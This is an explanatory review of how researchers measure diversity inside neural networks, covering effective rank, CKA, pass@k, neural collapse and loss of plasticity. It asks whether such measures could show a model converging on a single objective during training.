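# Measuring whether the parts of a neural network stay diverse during training

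## What internal diversity means and how it is counted

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps to reduce the error on example data. Designers build large networks from repeated parts, stacking layers of the same design that each contain many similar units. The design does not determine what each part will do. After training, two units that started with different random weights may do quite different things or be near copies of each other.

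Internal diversity is the extent to which the parts of a network differ. Most people measure it for practical reasons. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), researchers have used such comparisons to study how networks learn, how width and depth affect them and how robust they are, and to assemble groups of models that predict jointly. Another reason to measure it comes from AI safety. A trained model might contain a loose collection of tendencies, each active only in some situations, as shard theory holds, or it might contain one process that pursues one objective in every situation, a possibility that writers on learned optimisers discuss. Single-objective convergence is the hypothesis that training turns the collection into the single process.

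As a model trains, do its parts keep doing different things, or do they come to serve one process with one objective, and could a measurement show which is happening? If they came to serve one process, the parts might well grow more alike along the way.

### The parts of a model and the stages of its training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer receives a list of numbers for each token and produces a new list, which is the layer's representation of the input. Klabunde and colleagues stack the representations of N inputs into a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. Most measures of a network's interior start from such a table.

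A layer of the usual design contains several attention heads, each of which controls how much information one token's representation takes from the others. Some models also have experts, which are parallel sub-networks, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Layers, heads and experts are all components, meaning parts that one can compare with others of their kind. Directions in the representations are also components, as are whole models in an ensemble, a set of separately trained models that make predictions together.

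Language models are trained in several stages, which *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes for a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Two much shorter stages follow, the first on material that strengthens mathematics, code and general knowledge, and the second on long documents. These stages produce the base model, and all later training is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and receives a reward only when a check confirms them, for instance against the known solution of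 a mathematics problem. The name RLVR comes from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024).

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one moment during training. Ettinger and colleagues released all of their intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can measure the same model at different points in its training. For most models, the developer releases only the finished version or nothing at all.

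The order of the post-training stages also varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions. Its models include Apertus 1.5, which went through reinforcement learning before DPO, and a variant of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Comparing only a base model with its finished version does not show which stage changed the measured value.

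### Three ways to put a number on diversity

One family of measures counts. Suppose four components share some work. If each does a quarter of it, there are plainly four working parts. If one does 85 per cent and the others 5 per cent each, "four" is still true but misleading. The effective number corrects for this. It is the number of equally weighted items that would be as varied as the unequal ones observed, and for shares p₁, p₂ and so on the formula is

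D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The negated sum is the Shannon entropy of the shares. For four equal shares, each term 0.25 × ln 0.25 is about −0.347, so the entropy is 1.386 and the effective number is exp(1.386), or 4. For the unequal shares, 0.85 × ln 0.85 is −0.138 and each of the three terms 0.05 × ln 0.05 is −0.150. The entropy is about 0.588 and the effective number is 1.8, so the work is spread about as widely as it would be over slightly fewer than two equal parts. Effective rank applies this formula to the directions that a set of representations uses.

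The idea comes largely from ecology, where the items are species. *Entropy and diversity* (Jost, 2006) gives the example of a community of sixteen equally common species, which is twice as diverse as one of eight, although their entropies are 4 and 3 bits. Entropy measures the uncertainty about which species the next sample will belong to. Taking the exponential turns that uncertainty into a count, which doubles when the number of equally common species doubles.

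An "effective" number can be calculated in more than one way, so two papers that report one may not be measuring the same thing. Ecologists use a family of counts called Hill numbers, in which a parameter q sets the weight of rare items. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) singles out q = 1, the exponential of entropy, as the version that weighs rare and common types evenly. The unequal shares above give 4 with q = 0, since every item counts in full, and 1.4 with q = 2. A later book under Jost's title, *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), warns that a scientist might choose, consciously or not, whichever measure best supports the conclusion they want.

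A more serious weakness is that the formula depends only on shares. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) criticizes Hill numbers in general for treating all items as completely dissimilar. Four experts that each handle a quarter of the tokens have an effective number of 4 even if all four compute the same function.

Pairwise similarity measures compare the representations that two components produce from the same inputs. Comparing these entry by entry would be useless because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, and two networks that differ only in that order are equivalent. Each measure is therefore designed to ignore certain changes, such as reordering, rotation or uniform scaling. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common choice, gives a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two sets of representations arrange the same inputs. Rotating or uniformly rescaling either set does not change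 the score.

With more than two components, researchers usually average similarity over all pairs, which can hide how the similarity is distributed. For example, six components with a mean similarity of 0.4 might all be moderately alike, or they might form two sets of three identical components, with zero similarity between the sets.

Output disagreement is the share of inputs on which two classifiers' predictions differ. It doesn't measure differences inside the models. It is also easy to misread because accuracy limits it. Klabunde and colleagues explain that two models can disagree on at most the sum of their error rates. Two models that are each right 60 per cent of the time can differ on up to 80 per cent of inputs, but once both reach 95 per cent, they can differ on at most 10 per cent. Disagreement that falls during training may therefore mean only that both models learned the task,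 so some researchers divide it by the error rate or rescale it to the possible range.

For models that write text, a related quantity is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. They generate n answers to a problem, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

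pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. The fraction is the probability that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. The average over all problems is the model's score. With ten answers of which two are correct, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The obvious shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵, gives 0.67, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. The formula also assumes that the n answers are independent draws for the same prompt, a condition that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) finds broken when people put the number of test cases in place of n.

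Variety in a model's attempts can raise pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, but pass@k does not measure variety directly. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves one and never solves the other. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but at k = 10 the more varied model scores 0.999 and the other still scores 0.5. Chen and colleagues saw the same effect when they changed the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100, since more varied attempts are more likely to include a success. But a hundred different wrong answers still score zero, so a low pass@100 can mean too little variety or too little skill.

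### Structure, function and goals

These numbers describe different things, so "diversity" alone is too vague a term for them. Structural diversity is difference in weights or activations. Functional diversity is difference in what the parts compute. Goal diversity is difference in what the system's behaviour aims at. Any of these can change while another stays the same.

Networks that produce the same output can differ in their internal structure. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that output the same picture of a skull. One evolved gradually in an open-ended search, and the other was trained in the ordinary way on that single image. Each neuron's activity over the whole picture is itself a picture, so every step of the construction can be seen, and the two networks had almost nothing in common inside. The conventionally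 trained network had split single concepts into disconnected, redundant pieces. This is a toy case, but the pattern also appears elsewhere. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks with the same task and training objective developed different internal mechanisms depending on their starting weights.

Conversely, two networks can have identical representations below the last layer but different outputs. Swapping two labels in the last layer of a copied classifier leaves every representation below that layer identical to the original's, but changes the output for every input that the original assigned to either label. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that we cannot generally expect measures of representations to correlate with measures of outputs.

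Agents can share a goal and still differ in function, and this distinction matters most for single-objective convergence. *Learning Roles* (Balch, 1997) simulated soccer teams of four mechanically identical robots. Each robot had three skills (go to the ball, get behind it, drop back) and learned which to use when it was behind the ball and which when it was not, so there were nine possible policies. In one condition, all four robots received the same reward whenever the team scored and the same penalty whenever it conceded. All ten teams split into roles, with one forward, one or two goalies, and one or two robots in between. In the other condition, only the robot nearest the ball received the reward or penalty, and all ten teams ended up with four identical forwards. Balch measured diversity as entropy in bits, which was 1.5 for the mixed teams and 0 for the uniform ones, equivalent to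 about 2.8 effective roles and 1 respectively.

Training with one shared objective produced different parts, while training with four separate rewards produced identical ones. Treating falling diversity as a sign of convergence on a single objective would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion in both conditions.

*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) works out when a single team reward favours agents that behave differently. Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks, and the team's reward is the average of the two task scores. If a task's score is the largest effort that any one agent puts into it, specialists that each put all their effort into a different task earn 1, and identical agents earn 1/2. If the score is the smallest effort, specialists earn 0 and identical agents still earn 1/2.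 The paper proves that differences in behaviour bring no gain if dividing a fixed amount of effort on a task more unevenly among the agents never raises that task's score.

Unlike robots, the parts of a network, such as attention heads, are not given rewards, but the same reasoning applies. A process with one objective may need very different parts, and near-identical parts need not share an aim. These numbers alone therefore don't show that a model has converged on a single objective; that conclusion also needs evidence about what the model's behaviour aims at.

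### Four questions for every case

Each of the cases that follow has to answer the same questions:

1. What does the number compare?
2. Did anyone follow it across checkpoints?
3. When it fell, did something that matters get worse?
4. Did the fall come before the loss?

A low diversity value in a finished model does not show that diversity declined during training, because the components may have been alike from the start. Measuring diversity at several checkpoints would show whether it fell. Repeated training runs also help, because much can depend on the starting weights.

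A fall in diversity does not always hurt performance, either. In soccer, the mixed teams did better. They beat a hand-coded opponent by an average of 6 points to 4, while the uniform teams lost by the same margin. *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging* (Balch, 1999) studied a different task, in which robots collect coloured objects and carry them to bins. The shared reward again produced the most diverse teams, but they performed worst. Across the reward schemes, Balch found a strong negative correlation between diversity and performance, because having more robots follow the same sensible strategy was a better way to collect objects.

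A diversity measure could serve as a warning only if it changes before accuracy drops. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) follows small image classifiers whose accuracy rises early in training, drops, and then recovers. It tracks how many hidden units take part and how evenly the predictions cover the available classes. Both measures reached their low point together with accuracy and then rose again, though participation never returned to its initial level. This links diversity to harm during training, but the measures give little warning beyond what the accuracy curve already shows. *Training Deep Visual Networks Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (2026) reports an internal stability index that often settled before accuracy had levelled off, but this early signal preceded the ordinary end of learning rather than a drop in accuracy.

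## How many directions a language model's representations use

A layer with a few thousand neurons could vary its output in a few thousand independent directions. In practice, most of the variation lies along far fewer, and effective rank estimates how many. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked effective rank through the training of several open language models. During pretraining it fell, rose and fell again, while the models' prediction error went down almost steadily.

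### From a table of activations to one number

Li and colleagues give a model 15,000 passages of web text, each up to 512 tokens long, and keep the last layer's representation of the last token in each passage. The model predicts the next token from this representation, which can draw on everything earlier in the passage. After subtracting each neuron's average, they compute the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of neurons varies together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the independent directions in which the representations vary, and the eigenvalues give the variance along each direction. Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of the eigenvalues gives that direction's share of the variance. The effective number of these shares is the effective rank, which the paper calls RankMe.

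Suppose a layer has two neurons, and four passages produce the representations (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both neurons already average zero. The variance is 4.5 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second, so the shares are 0.9 and 0.1. Their entropy is 0.325, and the effective rank is exp(0.325), or about 1.4. The layer uses two directions, but the effective rank is closer to one because 90% of the variance is along the first axis.

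Effective rank depends only on each direction's share of the total variance, so it can fall without any direction losing variance. Four directions with a variance of 1 each have an effective rank of 4. If the first grows to 13 and the others stay at 1, the effective rank drops to about 2.

Li and colleagues also measure how steeply the eigenvalues decline. Sorted from largest to smallest, they roughly follow a power law in which the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−α). At α = 1, the second direction has 1/2 the variance of the first and the third has 1/3. At α = 2, they have 1/4 and 1/9. With four directions, the effective rank is 3.5 at α = 1 and 2.4 at α = 2, so a larger exponent normally goes with a lower rank. The exponent has the advantage of not depending on the layer's width. At α = 1, eight directions have an effective rank of 6.1 and four have 3.5, although the eigenvalues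 decline equally steeply in both cases.

Effective rank also depends on the layer. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) traces it through the layers of Pythia models as they choose between answer options. The rank falls in the middle layers and rises again in the late ones, where the representations become organised around comparing the options. Comparing a middle-layer rank from one model with a last-layer rank from another is therefore not very informative. Changes over training are safer to compare, because Li and colleagues found the same sequence of rises and falls at intermediate layers as at the last one.

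### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues used two families of models whose developers had released intermediate checkpoints. The Pythia models, from the research group EleutherAI, ranged from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and all trained on the same data in the same order. The OLMo-2 models, predecessors of Olmo 3, had 1 billion or 7 billion parameters and trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Effective rank went through the same three phases in both families.

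Effective rank collapsed first, during the short period in which the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, ramps up. Checkpoints from this phase produce repetitive text with little connection to the context. In the second phase, expansion, effective rank grew two- to threefold. In the third, compression, variance concentrated again in the leading directions. Late checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B show signs of further rounds of expansion and compression.

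Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of a lookup to find out what the models were learning in each phase. The lookup finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. On TriviaQA, a collection of factual questions, that run was at most five tokens long in 89 per cent of cases, so agreement with the lookup mostly reflects knowledge of short phrases. Agreement rose during the expansion, peaked towards its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

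Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both the expansion and the compression. On TriviaQA, it improved mostly during the compression. Li and colleagues conclude that the models learn short phrases during the expansion and learn to use longer stretches of context during the compression. The second claim is less secure than the first, because they infer the use of long context from the gain in accuracy and do not measure it separately.

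In each of six models, SciQ accuracy correlated strongly and negatively with effective rank, with coefficients between −0.62 and −0.89. But any two quantities that drift over the same training run will correlate, whether or not one affects the other. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

Even so, the results show that a falling rank does not by itself mean that training is going wrong. Rank fell twice in the same pretraining runs. During the first fall, the models were producing repetitive nonsense, and during the second, they were getting better at answering questions.

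### Why rank might rise and then fall

Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. One linear map turns each input into a few features, and a second turns those features into a score for each class, with classes standing for tokens. The model learns by gradient descent on cross-entropy. This loss, which is also used to train language models, is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability.

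This model learns frequent classes before rare ones. It also puts new information mostly into directions that are already strong, because each direction grows at a rate proportional to its current strength. At first the frequent classes separate, and the feature directions line up with the classifier's. Both then spread out as the model becomes confident about the frequent classes, and effective rank rises. Later the rare classes begin to separate. There are more classes than directions, so the model has to reuse directions. The strongest one grows faster than the others, and effective rank falls.

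The paper tests this account by removing one condition at a time. When all classes are equally frequent, the rank keeps rising and no compression follows. The same happens when the model has nearly as many directions as classes (three for four classes). With squared error in place of cross-entropy, the rank rises and soon levels off. In the toy model, compression therefore requires unequal frequencies, a shortage of directions relative to classes, and cross-entropy. Language models meet all three conditions because some tokens are far more common than others, the vocabulary is much larger than the width of a layer, and training uses cross-entropy.

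It is unclear whether this explanation applies to language models. The toy model is linear, and the analysis assumes that learning from one example does not change the output for any other, which Li and colleagues concede is unrealistic for a language model. If the explanation does apply, compression comes from having to predict many rare tokens with too few directions, which does not require the model to converge on a single objective.

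### What the leading directions are worth

Even if compression strengthens the leading directions, a model can answer questions about as well without them. Li and colleagues deleted directions from trained models and tested the models on SciQ again. Pythia-1B normally answers 0.838 of the questions correctly. With only its ten leading directions, it scored 0.225, no better than guessing among four options, and with the top fifty it scored just 0.318. When they deleted the top ten and kept everything else, it scored 0.849, slightly higher than the intact model. OLMo-2 7B showed a similar pattern, scoring 0.970 intact, 0.155 with only the top ten and 0.966 without them.

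Li and colleagues take this as a reason to measure the whole spectrum instead of a few leading directions. It also points to a weakness of effective rank. The leading directions influence it most because they have the largest shares, yet the models can do without them on this test. Effective rank may fall because a few dispensable directions have grown while the ones that carry the answers are intact, as in the example where one variance rose from 1 to 13, or because the useful directions have shrunk. Only a test of what the model can do will distinguish the two cases. SciQ is a single multiple-choice test, though, and the leading directions may matter more elsewhere.

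### Opposite movements in post-training

For post-training, Li and colleagues studied Tülu 3.1 8B, which the Allen Institute for AI made from the base model Llama 3.1 8B by SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Effective rank rose steadily during SFT, rose again during DPO, and fell steadily during RLVR.

A plausible explanation for the rise during DPO is that the DPO loss has the same form as the contrastive losses common in image models. Those losses train a network to tell a matching example from a non-matching one, and they also spread its representations out as it learns to do this.

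A higher rank was not always better, and in one experiment it accompanied greater sensitivity to the choice of fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 1B from successive pretraining checkpoints on one set of conversations. Later checkpoints had a higher effective rank and fitted unseen conversations from the same set better, but on a different set their error stopped falling or rose slightly. Li and colleagues also used a language model to judge the fine-tuned models against versions fine-tuned on the second set, and their win rate fell from 14 to 9 per cent as pretraining went on.

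To test problem solving after RLVR, the researchers sampled 512 answers to each problem in AMC-23, a benchmark drawn from the American Mathematics Competitions. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model did better at pass@16 than the DPO model it started from, but at pass@256 it did worse than both the DPO model and intermediate RLVR checkpoints. It had become more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts, but it could no longer solve some problems that the earlier model solved once in a great many attempts. That fits with a loss of variety in the sampled answers. It is much weaker evidence that the lower rank caused the loss, since the rank and the pass@k scores come from the same run and RLVR was changing many other things in the model.

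Later studies suggest that RLVR need not reduce success at high k. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems and finds that some the base model could not solve in 256 attempts became solvable during training. However, losses on other problems increasingly cancelled the gain. When the training updates came only from problems on which all eight sampled answers had failed, pass@256 rose above that of the base model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the losses among problems at the edge of the base model's ability, where correct solutions are so rare that the model can settle on a wrong approach during training before it has sampled a right one.

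Scale or the training recipe may also matter. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model without prior SFT. The model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. So the drop that Li and colleagues saw on AMC-23 is not a general rule. Even if RLVR regularly lowers effective rank, a lower rank need not mean that the model can solve fewer problems.

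One would also most expect a model to converge on a single objective during RLVR, because every update serves a reward for being correct. The falling rank is compatible with such convergence, but it is just as compatible with the model becoming more consistent at mathematics without acquiring a general aim.

### Convergence as part of successful training

Some researchers try to make representations converge. *Right Makes Might* (2026) finds that during reinforcement learning, the last layer's representations of different correct solutions partly converge on their own at one particular token. Its proposed method, Hidden-Align, adds a loss term that pushes them closer together. The hypothesis is that the model will then retain what the correct solutions have in common and reason more reliably.

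Representations converge more thoroughly in image classifiers. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied networks that continue training after they already classify every training image correctly. The last layer's representations of images in the same class then become nearly identical, while the class averages remain distinct and spread out as evenly as possible. The researchers call this neural collapse. With ten equally common classes, the representations end up varying in only nine directions, however many neurons the layer has. Measured by effective rank, this is a severe loss of diversity, even though the network makes no mistakes on its training data.

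The original paper also suggested that neural collapse improves performance on new images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms the collapse on training images but finds that the representations of test images do not collapse in the same way. Collapse on the training set is therefore a poor explanation of performance outside it. *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view using a broader measure, which includes neural collapse as a special case. It measures how strongly training reshapes a network's features, based on the tendency of strong reshaping to produce low rank. Stronger reshaping did not always improve predictions.

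### Where low rank went with damage

The best-known case of harm comes from continual learning, where a network keeps training as its tasks change. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave networks a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of image apart. The networks reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear network, and in some settings worse, though the tasks were no harder. They had lost plasticity, the ability to learn something new. Loss of plasticity differs from forgetting, which is worse performance on old material.

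To look for causes, Dohare and colleagues used a problem that needed less compute: recognizing handwritten digits whose pixels they reshuffled for each of 800 tasks. As accuracy declined, the weights grew, effective rank fell, and up to 25 per cent of the units died, meaning that they output zero for every example. A dead unit passes back no gradient, so its incoming weights stop changing. The researchers suggest that each task leaves behind a low-rank solution, which is a poor starting point for the next task.

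They also write that a falling rank is "not necessarily a problem", and their comparisons support this. A method called Shrink and Perturb, which shrinks all weights and adds a little random noise, almost eliminated the loss of plasticity on the digit problem, though its effective rank was lower than with ordinary training. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, had about the same rank as ordinary training but lost more plasticity. The researchers' own remedy, continual backpropagation, gives new random weights to a few of the least-used units during training. On a problem with a growing number of image classes, it kept rank high, left almost no dead units and fully prevented the loss of plasticity. Adding variety clearly helped in these experiments, but effective rank did not reliably predict which methods would work.

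Their ranks can't be compared with those of Li and colleagues. On the digit problem, they compute the shares from singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. For the four passages in the earlier example, this gives 1.8 instead of 1.4. In other experiments, they count the directions needed to cover 99 per cent of the sum of the singular values and call this number the stable rank.

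Loss of plasticity shows up when a network has to learn the next task, so a test of what it already knows would not detect it. Rising scores on SciQ and TriviaQA during compression therefore don't rule out that a language model is becoming a worse starting point for further training.

Results in reinforcement learning are also mixed. In *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained agents on generated physics tasks at three levels of complexity. At the highest level, effective rank started high and then dropped sharply while the agents learned poorly. Limiting the size of the weights and changing how the agents predicted future reward reduced the drop and improved learning. At the two lower levels, the same changes also produced better agents, but with a lower final rank. The researchers suggest that how the rank changes during training may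 be more informative than how high it is.

Effective rank does not always track performance, so monitoring it can miss the worst training failures. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) studies web-browsing agents trained with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. In a model with 4 billion parameters, one learning rate made the agent worse and collapsed the effective rank of a late layer. Another made the agent fail completely but left the rank unchanged or higher. In a model with 8 billion parameters, some learning rates reduced the late-layer rank to about two, yet the model's top prediction stayed the same in 78 to 95 per cent of cases. The predictions collapsed only at the highest learning rate, where the rank was still high.

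Collapse was clearly harmful in one machine translation experiment. *Representation Collapse in Machine Translation Through the Lens of Angular Dispersion* (Tokarchuk, Nachesa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts a vector for each word and picks the word whose own vector is closest. The loss is the mismatch between predicted and correct vectors, so the system can bring it to zero by giving every word the same vector. This happened when the word vectors were trained without constraints. The entropy of the eigenvalue shares, which is the logarithm of effective rank, fell to zero, and so did BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. Adding a term that pushes the vectors apart raised BLEU to 33.2, close to the 33.9 of a system with fixed random vectors.

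Ordinary translation models, which choose among words directly, cannot use this shortcut, and the output of their last layer showed no clear collapse. Spreading out the word vectors of the larger model still raised BLEU on two English–German test sets, from 41.9 to 42.6 and from 31.7 to 32.6. The gain was greatest for rare words, on which the unmodified model scored close to zero. Such a weakness barely shows in an average over mostly common words. Spreading out the last layer's output, however, did not help and often lowered the scores slightly. Spreading out the word vectors made the last layer's output less varied, even though it raised the scores.

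In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to forecast numerical series such as measurements over time. They tracked effective rank, averaged over all 28 layers, on both text and numerical series. On text, it fell from about 165 to 25 while the model became much worse at predicting text, a sign that it was forgetting language. On numerical series, it fell from about 50 to 27 while the forecasts improved. Whether a fall in effective rank is good or bad can therefore depend on the inputs used to measure it. The average also doesn't show that, on numerical series, the rank rose in the middle layers and fell in the early and late ones.

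### The Collapse Index as an early warning

The shape of the representations might be a better warning sign than the variance in each direction. In *Monitoring Neural Training with Topology*, Kalinowski (2026) proposes a Collapse Index based on topology, the study of features such as loops and cavities that survive stretching. The method links each representation to its nearest neighbours and fills in the triangles and higher-dimensional pieces that the links form. After each epoch (a full pass through the training data), it updates this structure around the points that moved most.

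The index is a weighted sum, with weights Kalinowski set by hand. The largest weight, 0.4, is for how close the latest changes came to the structure's loops, since a nearby change can easily destroy them. A weight of 0.3 is for how much a simplified description of the structure has changed since the previous epoch, and 0.15 is for how much of the calculation had to be redone because of the changes. The numbers of separate pieces, loops and cavities get 0.05 each.

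Kalinowski tested the Collapse Index on three small encoders, bert-base, sbert-base and a version of MiniLM. The paper refers to large language models, but these encoders turn text into vectors and do not generate text. He fine-tuned them for 30 epochs to score how similar two sentences are, and compared the index with IsoScore, which, like effective rank, depends on how evenly the eigenvalue shares are spread. On average the index reacted about 1.4 epochs before IsoScore. In sbert-base and MiniLM it reacted roughly four to five epochs before performance dropped. It was unreliable in bert-base, where on average a higher index preceded better performance.

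The lead times are also weaker evidence than they seem. For each configuration, Kalinowski picked the delay at which the index from an earlier epoch correlated best with later performance. This method always finds a positive lead, even when the index gives no warning, so bert-base's average lead of about three epochs is not evidence that the index predicted later performance.

A second set of experiments trained models from scratch to represent dated facts about people, places and events. The index reacted before IsoScore in 30 per cent of cases and at about the same time in another 40 per cent. Kalinowski did not set an alarm threshold in advance and count false alarms in healthy runs, and anyone using the index to decide when to stop training would need to know that rate.

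## How alike the representations of different layers and networks are

Effective rank describes one layer at a time. Two layers that each use fifty directions could arrange the same inputs quite differently, or one could be nearly a copy of the other. To measure how similar they are, researchers usually compute centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) counts among the most widely used measures for comparing networks. They use it to compare layers within a network, separately trained networks and experts. Researchers have found real redundancy with CKA, but a few unusual inputs can raise or lower the score.

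### How CKA works

CKA compares two layers without matching their neurons. For each layer, it computes the similarity of every pair of inputs as the dot product of their representations. It then measures how closely the two layers' tables of similarities agree. The score is 1 if the similarities in one table are proportional to those in the other.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA as a way to compare neural networks. Let X and Y be the two layers' representations, with one row per input. After subtracting each neuron's average, linear CKA is

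CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator is large when neurons in one layer vary together with neurons in the other. The denominator removes the effect of overall scale.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and four inputs produce the representations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Its two features are equally strong and independent. A second layer has a single neuron that copies the first feature, with values 1, 1, −1 and −1. The numerator of CKA is 4² + 0², or 16. XᵀX has two entries of 4 and two of 0, so its size is √32, or about 5.66, and the size of YᵀY is 4. CKA is therefore 16 / (5.66 × 4), or about 0.71, even though the second layer has lost half of what the first one represented.

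The CKA score changes a great deal when the features have unequal variance. If the first feature has nine times the variance of the second, a layer that keeps only the first scores 0.99 and a layer that keeps only the second scores 0.11. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that CKA depends on the square of a direction's variance, so the strongest directions dominate the score. Those directions may not be the ones that matter most. Pythia-1B, for instance, answered science questions about as well without its ten leading directions, so two checkpoints could score close to 1 even if the weaker directions that carried the answers had changed.

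Rotation and uniform rescaling leave CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes it. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure that ignores every reversible linear change cannot tell representations apart once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are input examples. This is a reason not to ignore stretching, even though the next layer's weights could undo it.

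CKA also changes little in response to small changes. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) uses CKA to compare a language model's activations under different instructions, and shows mathematically that the drop in CKA grows with the square of the change. Halving the change therefore reduces the drop to about a quarter.

### Long runs of near-identical layers

Kornblith and colleagues first tested whether CKA could match corresponding layers. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different starting weights. For each layer in one network, the most similar layer in another ought to be the one in the same position. Linear CKA identified that layer 99.3 per cent of the time, while the older measures did so between 1.4 and 45.4 per cent of the time. The gap was much smaller in transformers, the design behind most language models, where all the measures did reasonably well.

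They then made the classifier deeper by repeating its layers. Doubling them improved accuracy, but further repetition reduced it. With eight times as many layers, more than half of the network closely resembled the last layer. To see whether those layers were contributing anything, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer's representations. These classifiers' accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which confirmed that high similarity did indicate wasted layers in this case.

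Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, found a similar pattern in larger image classifiers. As they made the networks wider or deeper, a long run of consecutive layers developed very similar representations. They called this the block structure. Its appearance depended on the network's size relative to the training data, since narrower networks also developed a block when trained on fewer images. They could remove some of the layers in a block with little loss of accuracy.

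The similarity between layers in the block depended on a small group of images, so it is not clear evidence that the layers had lost their diversity. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, found that these images produced far larger activations than the rest in every layer of the block. The images had blue backgrounds in one training run and white backgrounds in another run of the same design. When the researchers left the most dominant 10 per cent of images out of the comparison, the block vanished in all three networks they examined, although the networks themselves had not changed. In one of them, leaving out 1 per cent was enough.

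The layers looked nearly identical by CKA because of a minority of the inputs, but this does not mean that they were all doing useful, different work. Layers can arrange ordinary images differently without much effect on the prediction, which would explain why some of them were dispensable.

Nguyen and colleagues also followed one network through 300 epochs of training. Part of the block was visible after the first epoch, and its outline barely changed after the twentieth. But the representations inside it kept changing, and so did the images that dominated them. The researchers saw this only when they compared each checkpoint with the finished network. If they had compared layers only within each checkpoint, the network would have seemed to settle early.

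The block did no obvious harm either. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks with a penalty that applied whenever a single direction accounted for more than 20 per cent of a layer's variance. The block disappeared and accuracy did not fall. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, accuracy rose slightly, but the researchers warn against crediting the gain to the block's removal, because the penalty may have had other effects.

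### Moving the score without changing the behaviour

A few inputs can also make similar representations look different. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, copied a classifier's last-layer representations of 10,000 images. In the copy, they moved one class of images further from the others, in a direction that left the boundaries between classes intact. CKA between the original and the copy soon fell to nearly zero, although a single linear classifier could still sort both sets with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Moving one image far enough had the same effect, since one very distant point can dominate the table of similarities.

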